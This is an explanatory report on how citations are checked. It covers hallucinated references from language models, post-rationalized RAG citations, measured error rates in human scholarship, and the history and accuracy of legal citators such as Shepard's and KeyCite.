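# Making AI Citations Checkable: Error Rates, Citators, DOIs and Verification Infrastructure

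## What has to be checked when a citation is checked?

A citation is a note that points the reader to a source for a statement. Scholars, lawyers, journalists and encyclopaedia editors have long used citations, and many AI systems now add them to their answers. In science, citations back an author's assertions, direct readers to earlier work and credit other scholars, as Baethge and Jergas write in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025).

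Legal citations serve similar purposes in less space. In *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation*, Martin (2013) gives the example of a US Supreme Court copyright decision whose standard citation ends "490 U.S. 730 (1989)", which refers to volume 490 of the court's official reports, starting at page 730. This identifies the decision and lets a lawyer find it in almost any law library or database. The citation also gives the court and the year, which help the reader decide whether the decision is worth looking up. According to a guide from the Claremont Colleges Library, a legal citation should also convey how strongly the authority supports the point, whether directly or only by implication.

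A writer who cites a source promises that it exists, that it can be found where the citation says, and that it supports the claim. Most readers also assume that the writer got the claim from the source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) refer to this assumption in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* when they call the citation marker in an AI answer "a promise about provenance", meaning a promise about where the information came from. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) separates three functions of scholarly citation (verification, credit and provenance) and argues that work on AI citations has dealt almost entirely with verification.

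### References from memory and references from documents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage with plausible words. Without a search tool, it writes references the same way. Names, titles, journals and years follow regular patterns, so the result looks like a reference whether or not the work exists.

Models cite well-known works more accurately than obscure ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to interference between stored facts. A model stores far more facts than it has separate room for, so they overlap, and it recalls a fact correctly when the fact's trace is stronger than the interference. Facts that appear often in the training text have stronger traces, and larger models have less interference. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern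 in terms of citation counts. The model recalls heavily cited works nearly word for word and pieces the others together from likely parts. Instructions that demand a formatted list and nothing else leave the model no room to answer "I don't know", and *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) warns that such constraints encourage plausible entries for works that do not exist.

A system with retrieval fetches documents and gives them to the model, which answers from them instead of from memory. The model can copy the title and address from a fetched document, so a copied reference nearly always points to something real. Copying does not guarantee that the document supports the sentence, or that the sentence came from the document. The model can also still write a reference from memory, which looks the same on the page as a copied one.

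### Six questions

"Checking a citation" can mean answering any of these:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Do its details match the reference?
3. Is the text the same version the writer saw?
4. Does it support the claim?
5. Does it still stand, or has a journal retracted it or a court overruled it?
6. Did the writer actually rely on it?

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A health article says, "A daily half-hour walk cut falls among people over 70 by a quarter," and cites Harrow and Lind, "Daily Walking and Falls in Older Adults", *Northern Journal of Ageing*, volume 12 (2019), pages 204 to 211. Neither the trial nor the journal exists, but this example assumes they do.

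### Existence and details

To answer the first question, a reader searches for the title in a library database or a registry, which is a shared database of publication records. This is an existence check, and for Harrow and Lind it takes a minute and no knowledge of medicine. But *CheckIfExist* (2026) points out that checking by hand means querying the databases one reference at a time. At a minute each, an article with eighty references takes more than an hour.

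Showing that a cited work does not exist takes more work than showing that it does. If no record turns up, the work may be a fabrication, but it may also be a thesis that nobody indexed, or the database may have failed to respond. Careful checkers distinguish these cases. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes software that sorts references into validated, suspicious and "unvalidatable", with the last category covering things like unpublished manuscripts. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, separates "not found" from "not checked" and never counts a failed lookup as evidence that a work does not exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) uses an even stricter standard, counting a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no matching record and the reference contains verifiably false information.

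Web addresses need a different lookup, because real pages disappear. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) look up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They class the address as stale if the archive has a copy and as hallucinated if it has never had one. The archive has gaps, as they acknowledge, so a real page that it never captured can be wrongly classed as hallucinated.

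Once the record is open, a reader can answer the second question in seconds by checking the citation's title, authors, year, journal, pages and identifier against it. A wrong detail in a reference to a real work is a bibliographic error. If the health article had given the year as 2018, a reader would still have found Harrow and Lind.

The hard part of checking a citation is deciding when its details are so wrong that the cited work does not exist. İlter describes chimeric references, fabrications that combine parts of real publications into one that nobody published. One of them has the correct identifier of a real paper on a method named Self-Refine, but it lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A reader who follows the identifier will find a real paper and may well stop checking.

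Researchers differ on when an incorrect reference counts as fabricated. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, check the title, authors, identifier, venue and year, and call the reference "fake" if any one of them is wrong. They allow ordinary variations in names and the usual differences between a preprint (a version made public before peer review) and the published article. İlter classifies an incorrect reference to a real, identifiable work as a metadata error, even if the title or an author's name is wrong. A real paper credited to the wrong conference is therefore fake under the *CiteAudit* rule but a metadata error under İlter's. Comparing two fabrication rates requires checking how each study defines fabrication.

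### Version, support and standing

Suppose Harrow and Lind posted a preprint in 2018 that reported a one-third reduction in falls. Reviewers then found a mistake in the analysis, and the published journal article reported a reduction of one quarter. A writer who read the preprint but cited the journal article would give the wrong number with a correct reference. To catch this error, the reader has to know which version the writer used and get a copy of it.

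*Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), makes the first part easier by telling authors to mark a cited preprint as a preprint. Many medical journals follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Even titles can change between versions, so İlter compares a cited title with both the first and latest versions of a preprint. Comparing two versions of a paper might take a few minutes, but if a web page's owner has silently edited it, a checker can't settle the matter unless someone kept a copy. The writer of the health article used the journal version.

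A support check means opening the source and judging whether it backs the claim, but the checker first has to find a copy. The *RefVerifier* software looks for a stored copy, then tries direct lookups by identifier, then a series of open-access services and finally Google Scholar. It then compares the title on the first page with the reference to make sure it has the right paper. A person without a library subscription goes through much the same routine. Once the source is open, a pinpoint citation, which names the exact page or passage, saves a good deal of searching. If page 208 reports a quarter fewer falls among walkers over 70 than in the comparison group, the source supports the claim.

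In a slightly different version of the trial, the title, authors and pages stay the same, but on page 208 Harrow and Lind report that walking helped only people who had fallen in the previous year. The reference still passes the first two questions but fails the fourth. This is a support error, which means that the source exists but does not back the claim. In the medical literature this is called a quotation error, even when nothing has been quoted. *SemanticCite* (2025) lists dropped qualifications like this one among the common forms, along with claims that appear nowhere in the source, findings credited to the wrong study, and selective citing that ignores contrary results.

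Support errors also vary in severity. Baethge and Jergas repeat an example of a minor one, in which an author wrote of "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In their example of a major one, a confident statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome cited sources that never mention the syndrome. Many researchers also count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding the review took from elsewhere, because the reader does not find the claim there in its original form and the wrong people get the credit. Human authors make all these mistakes, and researchers have been measuring how often since the 1980s. Checking support may take ten minutes if the paper is short and the citation gives a page number, but it can take an afternoon if the paper is long and in an unfamiliar field, and two competent readers may still disagree.

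The fifth question is what has happened to the source since publication. Journals retract articles and higher courts overrule lower ones, but a saved copy doesn't show this, so the reader needs a separate list of later events. ICMJE makes authors responsible for checking that they cite no retracted article, except to discuss the retraction, and treats the PubMed database as the authority on retractions for journals indexed in MEDLINE. Lawyers use a citator, an index that lists the later decisions citing a case and how they treat it. Such a list makes the check quick, at least for an outright retraction, while a reader without one would have to search everything published on the subject since. The check may also need repeating, because a source can be retracted or overruled afterward. A model writing from memory has no list to consult, and *sciwrite-lint* (2026) warns that it will cite a paper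 retracted for fabrication as readily as any other.

### Reliance

If the original trial, which found a quarter fewer falls, has not been retracted, the citation to it has passed five questions. But a language model could have written the sentence from what it learned in training, then attached whichever of five retrieved articles looked closest. The article would be real, current and on point, but it would have played no part in the answer.

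Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalization for citing a document that did not affect the answer. They call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital produces "Berlin" from memory and then cites a retrieved page stating that Berlin is the capital. Its output is the same as that of a model that read the answer off the page. Some systems fail the causal condition by design because they write the whole answer before searching for supporting documents.

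Reading the answer and the source cannot settle the sixth question, because the output is the same either way. Settling it requires a record of how the system produced the answer, or the means to run the system again with altered documents. Khan and Bhuyan reran their model with an altered document. The model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and had cited an article about him. They pasted four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the text about the cartoon instead, although the article on Ledger was still available.

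If a source supports a claim, it matters little whether the claim came from that source to a reader who only wants to know whether walking prevents falls. It matters more to someone who checks three citations in a long report and trusts the other ninety on the strength of them, because a system that attaches sources afterwards may have found support for those three by luck. Wallat and colleagues also point to law and medicine, where support is hard to judge and readers take the citation as a sign of how the answer was produced. *sciwrite-lint* reviews decades of research on citing habits, in which human authors also cite to persuade or cite works they have not read. ICMJE requires authors to be able to attest that their references support their statements, but its rules on references don't require the claims to have come from them, though an editor can at least ask a human author whether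 they did.

### Checkable and correct

A citation is checkable if a reader can find its errors with a known amount of effort, so a checkable citation may still be wrong. If the health article had cited page 308 of Harrow and Lind, anyone with the reference could have seen in a minute that the article ends at page 211. A fabricated reference with a full title and journal is also checkable, because a reader can look it up and find that it doesn't exist. A "personal communication" may be accurate, but the reader has no way to tell, and ICMJE discourages citing one unless it supplies essential information that no public source has. By this standard, an outside reader may be able to check an AI citation on the first five questions but not on the sixth. Even if the citation passes all six, the claim may be false, because Harrow and Lind may have run a bad trial.

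Software can reduce the work of checking, but it also wastes readers' time by flagging some sound references. Two figures measure this problem. The false-positive rate is the share of sound references that a checker wrongly flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. A checker with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision if few of the references are fabricated. For example, in a set of 1,000 references, a checker might catch 18 of the 20 fabricated ones and wrongly flag 5 percent of the 980 sound ones, which is 49. Only 18 of its 67 flags would be right, a precision of 27 percent. If half of the 1,000 references were fabricated, the same checker's precision would be about 95 percent.

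Wrong flags often have simple causes. For example, a program reading a PDF may drop a space, so the identifier runs into the next word, the lookup fails, and a valid reference looks invented. Someone has to check all 67 flags to find out which are wrong. That job stays with people under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which holds them responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI.

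## How often do human authors get citations wrong?

In 1985 de Lacey, Record and Wade compared 300 citations from medical journals, including the *BMJ*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with their sources. They found support errors in 15 percent of the citations and considered 6.3 percent of them seriously misleading, according to *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). Jergas and Baethge think this was probably the first study of its kind. The abscess example in the previous section was one of the minor errors, and the Korsakoff's syndrome example was one of the major ones.

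Later researchers have mostly worked the same way. They pick a few journals, draw a random sample of references, obtain the sources, and have one or two specialists judge whether each source supports the text. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) collects examples of the errors they found. In one major error, an article cited a paper by Lowe for the link between alcohol and oesophageal cancer, but Lowe's paper is about treatment and never discusses causes. In a minor one, an article stated that blood levels of retinol (vitamin A) had no association with later cancer, when the source had looked only at breast cancer.

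### Forty-six medical studies

Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies of citation errors, published between 1985 and 2024 and covering 32,074 "quotations", the field's word for places where a text cites a source. They estimate that 16.9 percent of quotations are wrong in some way (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). Major errors, where the source does not support the claim at all, occur in 8.0 percent of quotations, and minor errors in 7.8 percent. Citations of a review for a finding that the review took from elsewhere made up 5.3 percent of quotations in the 18 studies that reported them.

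Error rates vary widely between studies. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study of the same kind would probably fall, is 5 to 46 percent for all errors and 2 to 26 percent for major errors. Applying "one in six" to a particular journal is therefore a guess, and Baethge and Jergas themselves advise against relying on the exact figure.

Some of the spread seems to reflect real differences between journals. Mogull compares two studies of orthopaedic journals, with samples a year or two apart, that reported error rates of 34 and 18 percent. Their rates were similar for the journals that both studies sampled, at 22.8 and 20.0 percent for the American *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and 15.8 and 16.2 percent for its British counterpart. So the gap probably came from the other journals in the two samples. Prestige is a poor guide to which journals are careful, since Baethge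 and Jergas found only a weak tendency for journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often other authors cite a journal) to have fewer errors.

They also found no trend over time. When they plotted error rates against the years the studies covered, the line was almost flat, with a slope of −0.002 log-odds per year (p = 0.85). Nobody has detected an improvement, but the data are too scattered to rule out a slow one. The slope's confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.02, so starting from 17 percent, the data would also fit a fall to about 13 percent over ten years or a rise to about 20 percent.

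### Why 25 percent became 17 percent

In their 2015 review, the same two researchers had put the error rate at 25.4 percent, based on 28 studies. Nearly all of the drop to 16.9 percent ten years later comes from a change in how they counted.

Authors often cite one reference several times, so the error rate depends on how errors are counted. Suppose an article lists 10 references and cites them 16 times in the text, and a checker finds three wrong citations, two of them to the same reference. Dividing wrong citations by references gives 3 out of 10, or 30 percent. Counting each reference as wrong only once gives 2 out of 10, or 20 percent. Dividing wrong citations by all citations gives 3 out of 16, or 19 percent.

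Most of the medical studies divided errors by references and called the result a percentage. Mogull objects that it isn't one, because the top and bottom of the fraction count different things, and with enough repeat citations it could even exceed 100. Four of the studies he reviewed had reported both counts:

| Journals sampled | Errors | References | Citations in the text | Errors per 100 references | Share of citations wrong |
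|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy, 2001 | 52 | 199 | 272 | 26 | 19% |
| Dermatology, 1992 | 70 | 240 | 392 | 29 | 18% |
| Orthopaedics, 2007–8 | 136 | 200 | 398 | 68 | 34% |
| Orthopaedics, 2009 | 73 | 249 | 408 | 29 | 18% |

These four studies averaged 1.66 citations per reference. Mogull applied that ratio to the studies that had counted only references, excluded secondary citations as a separate problem, and arrived at an error rate of 14.5 percent across 15 studies. Baethge and Jergas made a similar conversion for 22 of their 46 studies, using a ratio of 1.56. When they also converted the 28 studies from their 2015 review, its error rate fell from 25.4 percent to 17.0 percent, almost exactly the new result.

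The conversion may overcorrect. In the newer review, the 22 converted studies average 12.7 percent, while the 24 that needed no conversion average 21.5 percent. Baethge and Jergas take this gap as a sign that their overall estimate is conservative, and Mogull's review suggests one reason for it. A team studying ophthalmology journals reported 50 errors in 200 references, counting only the first citation of each reference in an article. The correct rate was therefore 50 errors in 200 citations, or 25 percent, but Mogull's conversion assumes 332 citations and lowers the rate to 15 percent. Other teams recorded only the worst error for each reference, which also leaves errors out of the converted rate. The true average for medical journals could well be nearer one in five than one in six.

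### How far two readers agree

All these rates depend on raters' judgments of whether a source supports a sentence. Seven of the 46 studies reported their raters' agreement as kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was 0.73.

If two raters each flag 17 percent of citations, they will agree on about 72 percent of all citations by chance. With a kappa of 0.73, they agree on about 92 percent. That is good agreement for a task of this kind, although the second rater flags only roughly 78 of every 100 citations that the first one flags.

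Raters agree much less about minor errors. Jergas and Baethge found one study that calculated kappa for them separately, and it was only 0.26. If each rater called 8 percent of citations minor errors, a kappa that low would mean that the second rater confirmed about a third of the minor errors found by the first. Some of the disagreement is about how literally to read a citation. In an earlier study, Baethge came across sentences like "psychiatrists have long debated this", followed by references to a few contributions to the debate. Strictly, such a sentence needs a source showing that the debate has been long. He and his co-author accepted these citations anyway, and most researchers in the field seem to be about as lenient.

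### Outside medicine

Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations from journals including *Science* and *Nature* and found errors in 25 percent. About half of the errors fall into a category that most medical studies don't use. According to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’* (2020), 12.9 percent of the citations were "impossible to substantiate", meaning that no outside source could have supported the sentence. In a typical case, an article's whole methods section was one sentence stating that the authors had used the methods of an earlier paper, which can't show that they actually did so.

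That is a fair complaint about scientific writing, but a medical rater might well have accepted the citation. Without this class, the rate is 12.1 percent (8.5 percent unsubstantiated and 3.6 percent partly unsubstantiated). The study is therefore poor evidence that the famous general journals cite more carelessly than medical ones.

Smith, Cumberledge and a colleague later checked citations in five leading history journals and found an error rate of 24 percent. They had to leave out citations that pointed to a hundred pages or more of a book, and they think the true rate is probably higher. Jergas and Baethge cite an ecology study of 306 references in which 7.2 percent did not support the statement they were cited for, 11.1 percent were ambiguous and 5.6 percent were secondary citations, about 24 percent in total.

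For *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) extracted citations from open-access articles published between 2018 and 2020, removed self-citations, and emailed each cited author one citation with the paragraph around it. Of the 2,648 authors who replied, 16.6 percent disagreed that the citation was appropriate. Asked separately about support, 6.5 percent said that their article was unrelated to the statement and 1.6 percent that it contradicted it. The combined 8.1 percent is close to the 8.0 percent for major errors in medicine, although the two methods have little in common.

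Cited authors know their own work better than any outside rater, but they are not neutral about it. Only 2 percent of the people invited took part. Wakeling and colleagues attribute much of this to spam filters, but authors with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. Still, the respondents were not especially quick to take offence, since 44 percent of those who thought the citation oversimplified their article still called it appropriate.

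Wakeling and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines, although their rates ranged from 13 percent in the physical and environmental sciences to 20 percent in engineering. They suggest that earlier studies disagreed because their methods differed. This is plausible, but the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence when only 98 engineers replied.

### Wrong details and invented works

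Sassen (1992) notes in *Citation Accuracy in the Journal Literature of Four Disciplines* that researchers have been documenting bibliographic errors for over a century. Some of the studies that Hartley (2014) discusses in *Referencing references to reduce publication errors* report error rates of 20 to 25 percent. Such figures are even harder to compare than those for support errors, because researchers use different methods. Sassen points out that they differ on whether any deviation in a title's punctuation counts as an error, and on whether to compare the reference with the original document or accept a library catalogue or similar record.

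She also tested whether teaching people how to cite reduces errors. She checked 1,280 references in chemistry, psychology, library science, and English and American literature, and looked up how many graduate courses in each field dealt with citation. Library science required the most courses, yet its journals had more errors per reference than those in chemistry or literature.

Reference managers have not eliminated bibliographic errors. Santos, Peroni and Mucheroni (2023) analysed 729 articles from 147 journals across 27 subject areas and concluded that the errors have persisted for decades, and that their possible causes have multiplied in spite of these tools. By contrast, scriptorium's *Citation accuracy*, a documentation page for a citation-auditing tool, calls the errors "a long-solved problem" for people who use reference managers. A reference manager saves retyping, but if the stored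 record is wrong, it will insert the same mistake into every article that cites the work.

Humans have invented references too. Sassen mentions the psychologist Cyril Burt, who cited nonexistent papers to justify his research methods, and Zoltan Lucas, a Stanford surgeon who cited nonexistent publications of his own. Both cases came to light through investigations of misconduct. The error rates above can't show how common this is, because a rater needs a source to read. Jergas and Baethge excluded from their totals any reference too faulty for the original researchers to trace, which would have excluded invented works as well. Their figures therefore can't be used as a human baseline for the fabricated references that AI systems produce.

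### Are law reviews an exception?

In most fields, nobody systematically compares references with their sources before publication, but American law reviews do. Dewey and Zopfi-Jordan (2023), in *Mitigating Citation Errors in the Interlibrary Loan System*, call them a rare exception to the high error rates elsewhere and attribute this to their careful cite-checking.

Law students edit most of these journals, and checking footnotes is a large part of the job. Dickerson (2000), in *Citation Frustrations — and Solutions*, breaks it into ten steps:

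1. Read the instructions for the assignment.
2. Skim the article to learn what it is about.
3. Go through the text for spelling and punctuation mistakes.
4. Scan the footnotes for unusual sources that may take time to find.
5. Collect the cited sources in one place.
6. Take each footnote in turn, compare the source with the statement it supports, and put the citation into the required form.
7. Look up the sources, especially cases and statutes, in a citator to see whether they still stand.
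8. Check the citation form once more.
9. Write the editor a memo listing any problems and unfinished work.
10. Ask the editor afterwards how good the work was.

In the sixth step, students check whether the source cited in each footnote supports the claim, as the medical researchers did for a few hundred citations at a time. Dickerson advises students to keep copies of the sources in footnote order, with the relevant passages highlighted, so that an editor who finds a copy missing can assume nobody checked that source. The editor then rechecks about one source in every ten footnotes, or one in every five if problems turn up, and only the student checks the rest.

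Law professors do not seem more careful than other authors. The manual of Harvard's *Journal on Legislation*, which Dickerson quotes, told new students that "every article contains hundreds of mistakes", from wrong page numbers to false statements in the text. If printed law reviews are unusually accurate, it is because students correct these mistakes before publication.

In *At Least One Cheer for Law Reviews*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professor argues that a reader of a respectable law review can be fairly confident that the sources support the author's assertions. He concedes that a Holocaust denier who cited other deniers would pass the editors' check. His evidence is the effort that editors put in, along with some errors he and others found in the work of two historians. Neither measures how often law-review footnotes are wrong. A proper test would require drawing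 footnotes at random from printed law reviews and having specialists compare them with their sources, as Smith and Cumberledge did for history.

Mistakes do get through, though the two cases here can't establish a rate. Dickerson mentions that the *Washington Law Review* had to apologise in 1975 for printing a hoax quotation. *The Law Review Is Dead; Long Live the Law Review* (Pierce and Reuben, 2010) corrects in a footnote a percentage that another law review had printed as 47.35 instead of 43.65.

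The procedure would also miss some errors even if cite-checkers were more diligent. William & Mary Law School's *Interlibrary Loan Borrowing & Document Delivery* tells cite-checkers to verify the cited source but not the sources cited inside it, so an article can pass while relying on somebody else's misreading. Volokh (2006), in *Law Reviews, the Internet, and Preventing and Correcting Errors*, expects cite-checkers to catch the most blatant mistakes but worries about authors who unconsciously slant their account of a source towards their thesis. A second-year student may not know the subject well enough to notice the slant. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does Your Law Review's Cite-Checking Process Include Retraction Checking* (2024) asked readers whether any law review checked for retractions of the scientific articles it cited.

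Errors discovered after publication tend to stay in print. In 1998, Volokh cited work by the historian Michael Bellesiles. Other scholars discredited that work a few years later, and Volokh had no effective way to warn readers of his article. Sinder finds in *Correcting the Record* that law journals still lack standard policies for correcting published articles, so different versions of the same article circulate at the same time.

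Dewey and Zopfi-Jordan are probably right about bibliographic errors, because students check every citation against its source and law schools drill them in citation form. The University of Alabama School of Law's *2025 Bluebook Exam* (2025), named after the standard citation manual, has 63 deliberate errors in ten footnotes, and candidates must correct each one and name the rule it breaks. They lose marks for flagging something that was correct. There is little measured evidence on support errors, so the claim remains unproven for those.

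A low error rate in law reviews would not carry over to briefs and judicial opinions, because student editors do not check those documents. Lawyers and judges' clerks do use citators, but *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and Bcite for Case Validation Accuracy* (Hellyer, 2018) measured errors in those tools rather than in the citations that lawyers write.

### Why authors get citations wrong

Many authors probably have not read what they cite. One estimate of how many, from physics, is based on misprints. Two authors who each copy a page number from the original article will seldom make the same mistake, so when the same wrong number appears in many papers, most of those authors must have copied it from one another. The estimate was that 70 to 90 percent of citations were copied from other papers' reference lists by authors who had not read the originals. Jergas and Baethge think this goes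 too far, because a person can read an article and still copy the reference to it from somewhere more convenient.

Wakeling and colleagues describe stronger evidence from a study by Stang and colleagues, which examined how authors cited a commentary criticising a scale for rating medical studies. Among authors who cited the commentary indirectly, 98 percent presented it as supporting the scale. Stang and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of authors citing the commentary had not read it.

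Citing a review for somebody else's finding has a similar effect, because the author repeats the reviewer's account of the study, including any mistake in it, and the next author may repeat it again. Mogull puts the share of such citations at 10.4 percent across the seven medical studies that counted them, and at about a quarter in anatomy and emergency medicine. They are not always wrong, and a good review can be the best source for a general claim.

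Repeated citation errors can be harmful. *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature* (2024) gives the example of a 1980 letter that hundreds of later authors cited uncritically and that may have contributed to the opioid crisis. It is less clear how much harm citation errors do in general. In an earlier study, Baethge judged that 21 percent of the wrong citations he found were highly important to the paper's message and only 5 percent were negligible, but he and Jergas acknowledge that there is little firm evidence about the consequences.

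The way scientific papers cite sources also makes errors easy to overlook. Cumberledge told Times Higher Education that authors generally gave no page numbers, and that he and Smith once had to check a claim against an old 1,000-page medical textbook. Some authors in the Wakeling survey could not tell which statement their work was supposed to support, because the citing author had put several references at the end of a long sentence. Jergas and Baethge suggest that explanatory footnotes, as used in the humanities, would make it harder for misleading citations to go unnoticed. The 24 percent in history journals does not obviously support that idea, although differences in method make the comparison rough.

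Authors hear little about their citation mistakes. In the Wakeling survey, only 11 percent of researchers had taken action over an inappropriate citation of their work. Another 46 percent had seen one and done nothing.

### What hand-checking costs

Times Higher Education reported that Smith and Cumberledge took two months to check 500 citations, although their published sample contains only 250. They drew the sample from 500 articles with a total of 26,344 references. At the reported pace, checking all of those references would have taken almost nine years.

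Law reviews manage to check citations because they divide the work among many students. Dickerson's rule of thumb is to give a student who also has classes and job interviews one day for every ten footnotes, though beginners often need two or three times as long. At that rate, an article with 300 footnotes would take about thirty student-days, not including the editor's review.

Medical journals have no such workforce, so researchers usually recommend spot checks, which take little work but can easily miss errors. If four of an article's 50 references are seriously wrong, an editor who checks five at random has about a 35 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

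## How did citators make case law checkable, and how accurate are they?

A lawyer who cites a court decision has to know whether it still stands, and can't find that out from the decision itself. American judges decide cases largely by following earlier ones, a doctrine called stare decisis. Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, explains that a federal trial judge looks to the Supreme Court and the appeals court for that part of the country, while decisions from other regions can at most persuade. A later court can overrule a decision, which ends its authority on the point in question. It can also criticise the reasoning, or "distinguish" the decision, which means finding the facts or the law different enough that it does not apply. The evidence of whether a decision still stands is therefore spread across later decisions.

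In 1807, Simon Greenleaf, a lawyer in Maine, based an argument on an English decision that was no longer law. He later compiled *Overruled Cases*, an alphabetical list that appeared between 1821 and 1856. Critics complained that the list missed cases, according to Klemp-Skirvin in *Shepardizing citation research*, but one man could hardly have kept track of every case.

### Shepard's and the permanent address

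Frank Shepard, a lawbook salesman, began his index as stamp-sized notes on gummed paper for the margins of lawyers' case reports. LexisNexis, which now owns the product, dates the first index to 1873, though some scholars prefer 1875. Many rival indexes were published once and became outdated, but Shepard sold subscriptions and kept sending updates.

The index worked because American cases were already cited by volume and page, as in 490 U.S. 730, and those numbers do not change once the volume is in print. *Citation Indexes for Scientific Literature* (Adair, 1955), written by a former executive vice president of the Shepard company, explains the method with a made-up Massachusetts case at 101 Mass. 210. A lawyer looks up that volume and page in Shepard's and finds beneath it the volume and page of every later decision that cited the case. Some entries have a letter in front, such as "o"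 for overruled, "r" for reversed or "d" for distinguished. The entries come from the courts' own citations, so nobody has to decide which subject heading the case belongs under.

### Garfield's version for science

In 1953 Adair wrote to Eugene Garfield, who was working in Baltimore on ways to index scientific literature. Garfield had never heard of Shepard's. In Web of Stories' *Discovering Shepard's Citations*, a recorded interview, he recalls going to the city's central library to look at it and screaming "Eureka!" He had been studying review articles and saw each sentence that described and cited a paper as a ready-made index entry, but he had not worked out how to arrange the entries. Shepard's put the cited document at the top and listed everything that cited it underneath.

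Garfield's *Citation Indexes for Science* (1955) proposed the same arrangement for journals. His first argument was that scientists could look up who had criticised a paper before citing it, and so avoid passing on fraudulent or obsolete data. To test the idea, he searched more than 500 articles in one journal for references to a famous 1946 paper by Hans Selye and found 23. His *Science Citation Index* followed in 1964. Adair was one of several influences. An abstract of Henry Small's history of the idea, reprinted in infoDOCKET's *New Journal Article* (2018), also names H. G. Wells and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

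Garfield left out Shepard's labels for how a citing case treated the earlier one. In his sample entry, a letter shows whether the citing document is a review, an abstract or an original article, but not whether it agreed with Selye. A scientist would still have to open all 23 citing documents to find out. Shepard's covered about 30,000 new cases a year, few enough for people to read and label. Garfield thought the scientific literature might be 50 to 100 times as large. Kirschenfeld noted in 2016 that medical indexes still did not record negative treatment.

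### From a new decision to a yellow flag

Westlaw, the main rival of Lexis, used to carry Shepard's in its database. When it was about to lose that service, it launched its own citator, KeyCite. Lexis launched a new online Shepard's in 1999, and in May of that year the two companies presented their products to about 50 librarians in Brooklyn. *The Great Citator Debate* (Szymczak, 1999) records what Westlaw's representative told them about how an entry is made. Bloomberg Law has since added a third citator, BCite, but Shepard's and KeyCite have long dominated the market (LawNext, *New Citators from vLex and Paxton*, 2024).

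New decisions arrive from the courts electronically, and the first step is to find every case they cite. This takes care because a court may cite a case in full once and afterwards write only "Miranda" or "id., at 508" (Gao, 2025, *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*).

At Westlaw, a program then moved the decisions most likely to contain negative treatment to the top of the editors' list. It was right about half the time, and Szymczak questioned how useful that was. But the editors read every decision, so a wrong prediction changed only their reading order. They aimed to record appeals and other later steps in the same lawsuit within four hours, and comments by courts in other lawsuits within one or two days. LexisNexis likewise advertises lawyer-editors and a 29-step process for Shepard's.

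The editor's label determines the signal a lawyer sees next to the case. In KeyCite, a red flag means the case is no longer good law on at least one point, and a yellow flag means it has received some less serious negative treatment. Shepard's uses red, orange and yellow for warnings, green for positive treatment and blue for neutral discussion.

One of the cases Kirschenfeld examined shows how differently citators can describe the same history. A federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, decided *Mulhall v. Advance Security* in 1994. In 2003 it overruled part of that decision in a footnote to *Manders v. Lee*. When a later court relied on a different part of *Mulhall*, it added the words "overruled on other grounds" to its citation. Early in 2015, Kirschenfeld looked up *Mulhall* in KeyCite, in Shepard's and in Bad Law Bot, a simple program that searched decisions for such phrases:

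| | KeyCite | Shepard's | Bad Law Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative decisions listed | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Most negative decision | 787 F. Supp. 2d 961 | 787 F. Supp. 2d 961 | 767 F. Supp. 2d 1233 |
| Label | Declined to follow by | Criticized by | Overruled on other grounds |
| Signal | Yellow flag | Yellow triangle | None, only the phrase |

Kirschenfeld read the decision that KeyCite and Shepard's both listed first and judged both labels accurate. But a lawyer who read only the top entry in either product would have missed the overruling, which the crudest of the three programs had detected.

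The lawyer must also work out which part of the case the signal affects. A guide from the University of San Diego tells students who see a red flag to find out which point of law is no longer good, since they cannot use the case for that point. For *Mulhall*, this means reading footnote 52 of *Manders* and deciding whether it concerns the point in the brief.

### How often the labels are wrong

Hellyer, a law librarian, ran the largest test of citators. He took 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, published in January 1984 and looked them up in Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. He found 357 citing relationships (pairs of an earlier decision and a later one that cites it) in which at least one citator had labelled the treatment negative. He then read the opinions and judged the treatment himself.

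All three citators agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357, or 15 percent, according to law librarian Kristina Niedringhaus's review for Jotwell. They agreed on the type of negative treatment in 40. Measured against Hellyer's reading, the failure rate was 33 percent for Shepard's, 38 percent for KeyCite and 72 percent for BCite, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026). These rates count negative treatment that the citator omitted, labelled positive or neutral, or recognised as negative but described wrongly.

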